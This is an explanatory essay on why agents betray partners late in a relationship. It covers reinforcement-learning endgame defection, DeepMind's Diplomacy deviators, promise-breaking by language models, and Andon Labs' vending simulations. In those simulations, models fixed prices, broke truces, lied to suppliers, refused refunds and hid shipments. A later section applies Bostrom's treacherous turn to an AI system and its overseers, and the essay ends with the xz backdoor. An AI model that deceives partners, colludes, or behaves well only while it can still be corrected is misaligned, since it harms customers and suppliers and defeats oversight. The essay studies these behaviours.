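Affonso tested models as their developers had released them, so the results don't show where a habit like Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defection comes from. One possible source is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. Developers use it to train both language models and game-playing agents. If the reward is the agent's own score, training might teach late betrayal without anyone intending it.

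### How a learner finds the last round

Suppose an agent plays ten-round matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and can see the round number. Its partner is a fixed program that plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the agent defects and then defects in every later round. The agent starts out cooperating but occasionally tries defecting. Defecting in round 10 earns it 5 points instead of 3, and the partner has no chance to respond, so training makes that choice more likely. Defecting in round 9 earns 5 points and then 1, a total of 6 over the last two rounds, whereas waiting until round 10 earns 3 + 5 = 8. Training therefore discourages defection in round 9 and earlier, and the agent stops cooperating only in the last round.

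The outcome is worse if the partner is learning too. Once both agents have learned to defect in round 10, cooperating in round 9 no longer secures cooperation in round 10. An agent that cooperates in round 9 gets 3 + 1 = 4 points over the last two rounds, and one that defects gets 5 + 1 = 6. When both have learned to defect in round 9, the same comparison applies to round 8. The agents learn through trial and error to defect earlier, without having to reason backward from the last round.

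Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner can treat its partner as part of a fixed environment only while the partner is not learning, yet developers often justify using single-agent training methods by assuming that the partner is fixed. In the example, each agent learns that defecting in round 10 raises its score from 30 to 32 points. That gain lasts only until the partner also learns to defect in round 10, after which both score 28.

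An agent that can neither see the round number nor count rounds has to follow the same rule in every round. Against the unforgiving program, always defecting earns 14 points and always cooperating earns 30, so this agent learns to cooperate to the end.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same effect in tasks with no partner. In one, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or gain 1 point by jumping into a trap, where it then loses a point in every remaining step. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn to wait and jump at the last moment, while an agent without that information does best by never jumping. In another task, a simulated one-legged robot earned rewards for moving forward. When it could see the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, because falling then no longer lost it any reward.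 Last-round defection may be an example of a more general tendency to ignore penalties that would come after a deadline.

### Agreements in Diplomacy

In business relationships, unlike in a ten-round match, partners make explicit promises, their strength changes over time, and others may join in punishing a betrayal. The board game Diplomacy has all these features. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. On each turn, the players negotiate and then all reveal their moves at once. Two armies of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs another's support to advance, but the rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise.

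In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied broken agreements between AI agents playing the game. They started with neural networks that had learned to play without negotiating, first by imitating people and then by reward. They froze these networks and added algorithms for making contracts that each covered only the next turn.

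They tried two kinds of contract. Under a peace contract, neither player may attack the other's units or supply centres. An agent simulated the next turn with and without the contract and proposed peace if the contract improved its own chance of winning. The contract took effect if both players proposed it. The other kind of contract specified what every unit of both players would do. The agents estimated how much each such deal would raise each player's chance of winning and looked for the deal with the largest product of the two gains. They would therefore prefer a deal that adds 2 percentage points for each player (a product of 4) to one that adds 5 for one and half a point for the other (a product of 2.5).

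At first the agents had to keep their contracts. Under this rule, agents that could negotiate won up to 56% more often than agents that could not when they used peace contracts, and up to 2.5 times as often when their contracts specified exact moves. Because contracts helped agents win, losing access to them could serve as a punishment.

### Deviators and punishment

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator agreed to contracts but ignored them when choosing its moves. A Conditional Deviator assumed its partner would keep the contract, looked for the best move against that partner, and broke the contract whenever that seemed at all profitable. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

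The researchers tested two defences. Some agents refused all further contracts with anyone who had broken one with them. This reduced the deviators' advantage, but deviators could still have an advantage when few other players did this. Sanctioning agents went further and, for the rest of the game, chose moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. Such an agent would prefer a move that gave it a 20% chance and the deviator 10% over one that gave it 25% and the deviator 20%. When most players were sanctioning agents, a Conditional Deviator won less often than they did.

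These deviators were easy to punish because they broke contracts at the first opportunity. Kramár and colleagues built a third kind, the Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a set threshold and the danger of retaliation is below another. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator and six sanctioning agents, and kept the pair that gave it the highest win rate.

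The measure of danger is the smaller of two numbers: the winning chance of the deviator's strongest contract partner, and the combined winning chance of everyone except those two. It is about 14% at the start, when all seven players have equal chances, and 33% when three equally strong players are left. If the deviator has a 70% chance, its strongest partner 5% and the others 25%, the measure is only 5%, because the partner is too weak to do much harm. It is also 5% if the partner has a 70% chance, the deviator 25% and the others 5%. A partner that dominant will probably attack the deviator anyway, so the deviator has little to lose by provoking it.

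The best thresholds produced a very patient agent:

| | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a broken contract | 101 | 110 |
| Contracts honoured across all games | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Wins in games with a broken contract | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

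Punishment removed nearly all of the profit from betrayal. If the seven players' chances of winning add up to 100%, a lead of 1.7% means the deviator won about 14.5% of games and each sanctioning agent about 14.3%. The deviator's 53% success rate after breaking a contract may overstate the benefit of betrayal, because the deviator was often already in a strong position and might have won many of those games honestly.

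The Learned Deviator honoured 99.8% of its contracts, so a partner judging it by its record would have thought it almost perfectly reliable. That would have been a serious misjudgment, because it broke the few remaining contracts when the other players were least able to respond. The average also doesn't show that the breaches were concentrated in a minority of games, at most about 27% given the deviator's overall win rate, and that it kept every contract in the rest.

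The experiment gives limited evidence that training teaches late betrayal. The researchers designed an agent that waits for a good moment to deviate, and the search only determined how long it should wait. An agent free to learn any strategy might have learned something else. Still, neither threshold refers to the turn number. The deviator waited until it had enough to gain and the other players could do little to retaliate, which usually happened late in the game, if at all. Human players also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive moment late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the similarity may come from the design of Diplomacy, which can reward betraying an opponent who would struggle to respond.

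In the contract example, the dangerous week may therefore come well before week 52. If the buyer drops its other suppliers in the spring, it may be unable to punish a bad delivery in June, even with half a year of trade left. Its agent should track the buyer's ability to respond to a betrayal as closely as the time left in the contract.

Punishing a deviator reduces the sanctioning agent's own chance of winning, so each agent would do slightly better by leaving the punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, and that learning could gradually erode the sanctioning. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) suggests that agents may also need to meet again in later games or have reputations that follow them.

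### Language models in Diplomacy

The DeepMind agents exchanged only formal proposals. In the same year, Meta introduced Cicero, which negotiated with people in ordinary language and played about as well as they did. It combined a language model with a separate planning system and learned from records of human games. Meta also built Diplodocus for a version of the game without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Zijlstra, an expert player who still avoids the full opening that Diplodocus used as Germany because it means "going all in" on one alliance.

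 An agent trained to win may thus depend on an ally more heavily than a careful person would.

General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had four of them play France in eight games each and checked whether they kept their promises. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the clearest promise in France's messages, and another compared it with the orders France gave immediately afterwards. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises, Kimi K2 broke 51%, and the other two models were in between. The table shows the percentage of each type of promise that the models broke.

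| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. A model can stay neutral by leaving another player alone, but to support a unit it has to write a correct order for the right place and time. The game rejected 6% to 14% of orders in the wider set of models tested, and the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The judges were also not fully reliable. In a check on 50 messages, they agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

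Duffy, Paech and colleagues write that the models showed sophisticated timing in their betrayals, but they report broken promises by type, not by game year. Their closest evidence on timing is that the models mostly rated their relationships as neutral at the start and moved towards ally or enemy as the game went on. This shift could happen without any late betrayals, since players who need the same territory will eventually fight.

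Promises may also have held back OpenAI's o3, which stayed on good terms with the other players even when it had a large army. It beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale without negotiation, but by a statistically insignificant 0.65 points with it. The researchers suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. This remains a guess, because they did not test whether the two leads differed significantly.

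### Language models trained by reward

None of those models had been trained on Diplomacy, so their broken promises do not show how training by reward affects a language model. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompts called the two choices A and B and never named the game. Copies of a model played each other, and training made choices more likely if they led to a better score than in comparable matches.

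In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1 point per round. All the models initially scored more than that, but their scores fell towards it during training. They also learned to take as much as they could in the other two games. In one of these, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. The coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the stronger hand in rock-paper-scissors, and the players can exchange messages about their hands before claiming coins. The trained agents described their hands truthfully but then claimed every coin.

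Training against a fixed partner also led to deception. One small model played Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI that was set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit its partner. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 Nano gave a similar result.

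Every match in this training lasted ten rounds, so an agent could have learned when the end would come even without being told. In the prisoner's dilemma, points in each later round counted 10% less than those in the round before. This discount resembles a continuation probability of 0.9, but every match still ended after round 10, so the conditions favored an endgame effect.

Even so, the known end was probably not the main cause of defection. Piche and colleagues mention in a footnote that random match lengths did not change their results. After ordinary training, the agents defected throughout the match, not just near the end. Defection might have begun in round 10 and spread to earlier rounds, but the published averages do not show this. A simpler explanation is that the untrained models did not retaliate reliably, so defecting earned more reward in any round. Once both players always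 defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

### A training method that rewards reciprocity

Piche and colleagues had more success with a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training gives each choice a credit equal to the agent's advantage, which is its discounted score from that round on, minus the average in comparable matches. The modified method adds a second term:

credit = own advantage + β × γ × partner's advantage × weighted sum of own earlier advantages

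Here γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. In the prisoner's dilemma, γ is 0.9 and β is 0.5. The new term favours choices that help the partner when the agent has been doing well, and choices that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly.

The new term still works in the last round because it depends on the agent's advantages in earlier rounds. Suppose both players cooperate throughout every match, except that in one match the agent defects in round 10, the last round. It gets 5 points instead of 3, and its partner gets 0 instead of 3. The training program divides all scores by 5, so the two advantages are +0.4 and −0.6. Ordinary training would give the defection a credit of 0.4, making it more likely. But each earlier round's advantage includes later points, so the gain also raises the agent's advantages in rounds 1 to 9, and their weighted sum is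 1.45. The new term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.6) × 1.45 = −0.39, which reduces the credit to 0.01 and removes almost all of the incentive to defect.

In practice, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round, close to the maximum of 3 for steady cooperation. If both had always defected in round 10, the average would have been 2.8, so they did not regularly defect together at the end, though they may have defected occasionally. If the whole shortfall came from round 10 and the two players chose independently, each could have defected there in about 31% of matches. Unstable training runs may also have caused the shortfall, but checking this would require figures for each round.

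A new agent trained only to maximize its own score against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. But two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and training failed in all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which competing companies are unlikely to share.

### What other changes to training can do

Varying the length of matches is the most obvious remedy for a known end. *AI4GCC -- Track 3* (2023) suggests drawing the length from a distribution such as the geometric, in which every round has the same chance of being the last. The chance of continuing must be high enough to sustain cooperation, and any discounting in training lowers its effective value. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is one half. A continuation probability of 0.55 is enough without discounting, but a discount factor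 of 0.9 reduces the effective value to 0.495. Even above the threshold, always defecting remains an equilibrium, which fits the footnote by Piche and colleagues. An agent trained on random lengths can still learn when a relationship will end if the contract gives a date.

Developers can also hide the round number, but this stops an agent from learning a special rule for round 10 only if the agent cannot work out the number itself. Pardo and colleagues point out that when the time limit never varies, an agent can measure the elapsed time from the start. A language model that sees the history of a match can count the rounds, so developers also need to vary the match length.

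A third option is to keep the time limit but train the agent as though the task continued. At the cut-off, the training program adds an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. Pardo and colleagues trained the one-legged robot this way in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. In the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, continued cooperation after round 10 would be worth 27 points and continued defection 9. Cooperating in round 10 would then earn 3 + 27 = 30 points and defecting 5 + 9 = 14. But if the agents already always defect, the estimate is 9 whatever they do, so they have no reason to change. The estimate would also be wrong for a contract that does end at the cut-off.

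Rewarding an agent for its partner's outcome avoids this problem, because it gives the agent a reason to cooperate even when no future remains. If the reward is the two players' total score, cooperating with a cooperator in the last round earns 6 and defecting earns 5. Unfortunately, cooperating with a defector earns 5 and defecting earns 2, so the agent will also let others exploit it. Piche and colleagues observed exactly this in Trust-and-Split, as the average scores per round show:

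| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for own score | Trained for own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained for joint score | Trained for joint score | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained for joint score | Trained for own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained for own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |
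| Advantage Alignment | Trained for joint score | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Giving the partner's score less weight than the agent's own does not solve the problem. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner's points must count at least two-thirds as much as the agent's own to stop it from defecting against a cooperator in the last round. But at any weight above one quarter, the agent also does better by cooperating with a known defector in that round. No fixed weight can therefore make it both cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Advantage Alignment does better because it takes the history of the match into account, though its agents still took more than half from partners that cooperated unconditionally.

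Training with a variety of partners may also help. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small agents in matches, half against other learners and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced, so they learned to work it out during the match and adapt. An agent that adapts can be pressured into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such agents tried to pressure each other, both ended up cooperating. Agents that trained only with another learner, or that knew from the start whom they were facing, ended up defecting against each other.

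This does not show that varied partners prevent late betrayal. Each match lasted exactly 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues considered long enough to stand in for an endless game with such small networks. A more capable agent might notice the fixed end, and defection in one round of 100 would hardly affect the average.

Agents can also carry lessons from one game to another. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), language models practised on short games of known length before playing longer ones. One defected in the third and last round of a match, explaining that there were "no future rounds to consider for reciprocity", though it may have been able to reason this way before any practice. More worryingly, another agent learned in a six-round game without punishment that cooperation fails easily, then applied that lesson to a ten-round game in which players could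 punish each other. A company that trains its agent on many short contracts could likewise make it too suspicious for long ones.

### The same logic between an AI system and its overseers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to an AI system and its overseers. Suppose a system has goals that its developers would reject. While they can still retrain it or shut it down, it does best by behaving well, because they would correct bad behaviour. Once they can't, it loses that reason and may turn against them. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. Like the Learned Deviator, the system turns when the other side can no longer respond, not on a particular date, and its good behaviour before that point is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

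Critics object that such a system would need lasting goals of its own and the skill to hide them before anyone noticed. They argue that earlier, less capable versions would probably give themselves away, allowing developers to correct the problem. The first deviators in Diplomacy were easy to catch. But when Kramár and colleagues tuned a deviator against agents that punished every breach, the most successful version still broke agreements, but waited before doing so. Developers who train away each visible failure might also favour systems that fail later. However, Kramár and colleagues built the option of betrayal into their agent, and did not show that such a goal would arise by itself.

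## Simulated businesses that make and break agreements

Unlike Diplomacy players, a real company's suppliers and customers mostly don't expect treachery, so an agent that has to earn money can profit by betraying their trust. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, studies how language models behave in this position by having them run vending machines for a simulated year. Every agent knows when the year ends, so some might wait until the last weeks to break agreements.

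### One year, one bank balance

In Andon Labs' single-player test, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the location. It searches online for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and even trusted ones can go out of business. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but the lab scores each one separately.

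The instructions give a selfish agent a reason to behave worse at the end. They state that the lab will judge it "solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year" and that unrealized profits don't count, so a supplier's goodwill is worth nothing to the agent on the last day.

Some changes in an agent's behavior near the end of a simulation would be harmless. Unsold drinks are worthless after the last day, so a sensible agent stops ordering and clears its stock. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) mentions that Claude Opus 4.8 kept notes with names like "endgame_plan", which may have covered only this kind of planning.

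### The July games

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in the arena. They knew their rivals were AI agents, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. The agents soon began coordinating their prices. Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Over all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1, as reported in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

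Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five single-player runs, a record at the time. Both trade publications mistakenly give this figure as its result against these rivals in the arena, where it came second to Sol. The table lists the two tests separately and includes three newer models that competed in September, whose results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

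| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 (July) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 (July) |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 (September) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 (September) |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 (September) |

Kimi K3 finished the July games with about $3,200. The July arena figures come only from TechFeed's summary. The $400 gap between the first two is small for a test whose results vary by thousands of dollars.

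The count of broken truces is hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model made. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games, so it had many chances to break an agreement. Models also differ widely in how much they negotiate. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as large. A model that negotiates that much could break more agreements than one that negotiates less and still keep a larger share of those it made.

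The agreements also resembled illegal cartels. Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products anyway. Customers pay more while a cartel holds, so they gained whenever one of the agents broke its word. By contrast, a supplier that ships weak parts harms the partner who trusted it and helps nobody else. The eleven broken truces are therefore poor evidence that Opus 5 would cheat on a lawful contract, which a court would enforce, unlike a cartel agreement.

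### Why break an agreement so soon?

Sol did not wait for the end of the year, although waiting can be much more profitable. Suppose two machines sell 40 drinks a day between them, and each drink costs $1 wholesale. At an agreed price of $2, each machine sells 20 and makes $20 a day. Customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so an agent that charges $1.99 sells all 40 and makes $39.60. If its rival then starts a price war that holds the price at $1.10 for the rest of the year, each makes only $2 a day. The agent that broke the agreement gains $19.60 once but loses $18 on every later day, so the breach is profitable only on the last two days of the year.

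If the rival soon agrees to a new truce, breaking the agreement is profitable at any time of year. The agent makes $41.60 from one day of undercutting and one day of price war, compared with $40 from keeping the truce on both days. Opus 5 broke nearly two truces per game, which is consistent with rivals agreeing to new truces after a betrayal. However, it had two rivals in each game and may have broken only one truce with each.

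Nobody else punished a breach either. The agents could complain to management, but every message got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and according to TechRepublic, management never intervened. Rivals could respond only with their own prices. In the May games, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war against a competitor that had left the cartel.

An agent may also have been trying to beat its rivals, not just earn money. In an earlier arena test, Claude Mythos Preview's prompt included a threat to shut down less profitable agents after a year, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*. If two agents care only about finishing first, an agreement that earns each of them $20 a day helps neither. Breaking the agreement early is the better plan in such a contest, because one day of undercutting opens a $39.60 lead that the resulting price war does not close.

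All these explanations involve weak punishment or a prize for coming first. None requires an ending that is near.

### Do the breaches cluster near the end of the year?

The published figures do not show whether truces are broken more often near the end of a game, because they count breaches over whole games and give no dates. Even with dates, there would be too few breaches to tell us much. If fourteen breaches were spread evenly over a year, one or two would fall in the last month, and at least four would have to fall there to stand out clearly from chance.

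The refund figures have no dates either. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six arena games, while Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. Without a penalty, refusing a refund saves as much early in the game as late, so an agent that reasons this way has no reason to wait. If Opus 5 received about as many justified complaints as Sol, refusing saved it only about $110 per game, less than 2% of its final balance.

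Three of the lies in the September post have known dates. Opus 5.5 told one on day 6 and another on day 200, and Grok 4.7 told one on day 303. These examples were hand-picked, and three are far too few to rule out a cluster of lies late in the year. Even if agents told half of their lies in the last tenth of the year, three lies chosen at random would all fall outside that period one time in eight.

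Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to fix prices, it seemed to fear the consequences, in one case calling collusion "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote that ethics mattered more than a short-term gain. Cooperation based on fear of a penalty is only strategic, so it should weaken as the year runs out. Models' written reasons are weak evidence, but they make the last weeks of the year worth testing.

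A direct test would record the date of every agreement and breach, and count the agreements still in force each week. It would have some agents run the business for six months and others for a year. If the breaches move with the closing date, the ending causes them. Cost is an obstacle, since one simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5. A hundred years with Opus 5.5 would cost $47,600.

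### No cartels in September, but lies to suppliers

In four arena games in September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 formed no cartels. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But all three deceived their suppliers, in the arena or when playing alone.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. On day 6 of one single-player run, Opus 5.5 had just paid $1.35 per soda. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price, so the lie cut the model's cost per soda by about a quarter. On day 200 of another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed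 to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler whose real price was $2.55 to match $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that its other wholesaler charged $2.45.

All three dated lies went to new suppliers. The agent had no history of cooperation with them to exploit, so these were not late betrayals, even on day 303. They were ordinary dishonest bargaining, which can benefit an agent from the first email. Some of the other misconduct involved existing suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. That policy applied to every shipment from then on, so it did not involve waiting for the right moment.

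The change from July to September is weak evidence about collusion in general. Each group had three models, none of them in both groups, and the lab ran only a few games with each model. Earlier results also varied between models. In twelve runs of another business simulation, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine and Opus 4.8 in four, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in ten.

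### Models that suspect a simulation

A model that thinks its customers are imaginary may treat them worse than it would treat real ones. Fable 5 argued in one run that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". The July models also knew they were in a simulation, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*.

This suspicion can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided collusion because it wondered what punishments the designers had built in. Models may therefore cheat more or less often in the arena than they would in a real business, and the difference could vary between models.

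The effect might be especially strong in the last weeks. A person playing a business game knows that nothing carries over past the final day, whereas a real company still has a reputation and other customers after a contract ends. A model that believes it is in a game therefore has more reason to exploit the ending than one that expects to be in business next year.

In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) proposes a partial remedy. The lab also runs real businesses with AI agents, including a shop, a café and radio stations. The team copies an agent's full history from one of these businesses at a chosen moment and simulates only what happens next. Petersson reports that models then show much less suspicion, at least in the first few turns. The team used this method to replay a listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 trials per model,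 Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The same method could test for late betrayal. An experimenter could copy a real shop after months of honest trade with a supplier, tell half of the copies that the shop closes tomorrow and the other half that it stays open, and compare how each half handles the last invoice. If none of 25 copies cheated, the true rate could still be as high as 11%, so a firm answer would need more trials.

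### Announcing one thing and doing another

Andon Labs identifies lies by reading an agent's reasoning after the fact. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the comparison between private reasoning and public statements into the rules of a game. In each round, each of five agents wrote a private plan, announced in turn what it would do, and then made its real choice. Announcements carried no penalty and were not binding. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another.

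The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games of ten rounds and ran each combination twenty times. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish gives $5 worth of enjoyment and costs $2, and an expensive one gives $10 worth and costs $8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner is $3 better off, compared with $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who is the only one to order the expensive dish gains $6.80, while the others gain $1.80 each.

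The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five were copies of the same model. The last column gives the share of these breaches that the agent had already written into its private plan.

| Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 94% | 92% | nearly 100% |
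| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 28% | 21% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Public Goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 10% | 8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 1% | 5% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% | 33% | 4.5% |
| Average of all 18 combinations | 70% | 50% | 46% | 46% | 44% | 79% |

So about four in five broken announcements were planned. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless at least one player volunteers, GPT-5.2 mostly changed its plan after the others' announcements. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect what produces a model's choice. The planning prompt also has the agent state separately what it will do and what it will say, which may suggest to the model that the two can differ.

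Lying was most common in the first round, before anyone had a record to exploit, and then usually declined. It did not rise by more than four percentage points from round 9 to round 10 in any combination. The prompts didn't include the number of rounds, so this doesn't show that the models would resist a last opportunity to lie.

An agent can break its announcement without betraying anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, copies of Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% of their announcements by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left everyone better off. Copies of Opus 4.6 became much more honest after the first round, but only because they began to admit that they would order the expensive dish. Their earnings stayed at about $2 throughout.

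In the test of 25 models described earlier, Opus 4.6 always cooperated in the first round and still did so in most last rounds. Here the prompt told it to maximize its own outcome, and it defected almost every time from the start. The games also differ in other ways, since a diner can't punish one cheat without hurting the other three. Still, the contrast is a reason not to expect cooperation in one setting to continue in a new game with a new instruction.

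Groups that mixed different models did worse. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four copies of Opus 4.6 earned 2 cents per round, while the Opus agents averaged $2.62. The Llama agent tended to treat the others' announcements as commitments, but the Opus agents did not. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

### Telling immediate opportunism from late betrayal

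In most of the misconduct in these two projects, the agent breaks its word as soon as doing so seems to benefit it. Late betrayal requires the agent to wait, as the Learned Deviator does in Diplomacy.

| | Immediate opportunism | Late betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier record with the same partner | Missing, or already contains breaches | Almost clean |
| Effect of moving the end date | Little or none | The breach usually moves with it |
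| Cheapest protection | Small first orders and checks from the first day | Resuming checks before the partner has little left to lose |

In the contract example, the buyer's agent can expose an opportunistic supplier cheaply by placing a small first order and testing every part. A supplier that passes may still be waiting until week fifty-two to cheat. A deposit can deter both kinds of supplier, as a later section explains. The supplier's agent also needs protection, because a buyer can lie from the first email. For example, the wholesaler that matched Opus 5.5's invented price could have asked to see an invoice.

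## Software suppliers that turned on their users after earning trust

The agents in Andon Labs' simulations mostly cheated as soon as cheating benefited them. Some people who attack real software have been more patient, first supplying something useful and then turning it against the people who relied on it. Software suits late betrayal because users often accept a program's updates without looking at them.

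### Two years of useful work on xz

xz is a free library for compressing files, and many Linux systems include it. In 2021 Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. That October, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending small improvements. More than two years later, the same contributor hid a backdoor in xz, which is a secret way into the computers that run it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the steps from public emails and code changes.

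| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change |
| April to June 2022 | Other accounts press Collin by email to share control of the project |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds code to the project directly |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan hides the backdoor and publishes it in version 5.6.0 |
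| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes an adjusted backdoor in version 5.6.1 |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a software developer, privately reports the backdoor |

Jia Tan earned trust mainly by doing real work for Collin, an overstretched volunteer. The accounts that pressured Collin were probably fakes created to help Jia Tan. In June 2022, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

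The Intercept (2024) reported that Jia Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. Jia Tan could also publish releases, and arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service. The most valuable access was to machines running Debian, Fedora and some other Linux systems, where the program that handles remote logins loads xz's code indirectly. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on those machines without logging in.

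Little visibly changed in February 2024. Jia Tan put most of the hidden code in test files, which few people would try to read, and put the part that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the public source code.

The xz backdoor was discovered largely by luck. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described noticing that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund was not a security researcher and at first blamed Debian's packaging. The attacker had contributed to xz for almost 28 months before adding the backdoor. It had been there for 34 days when Freund found it, but had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux systems.

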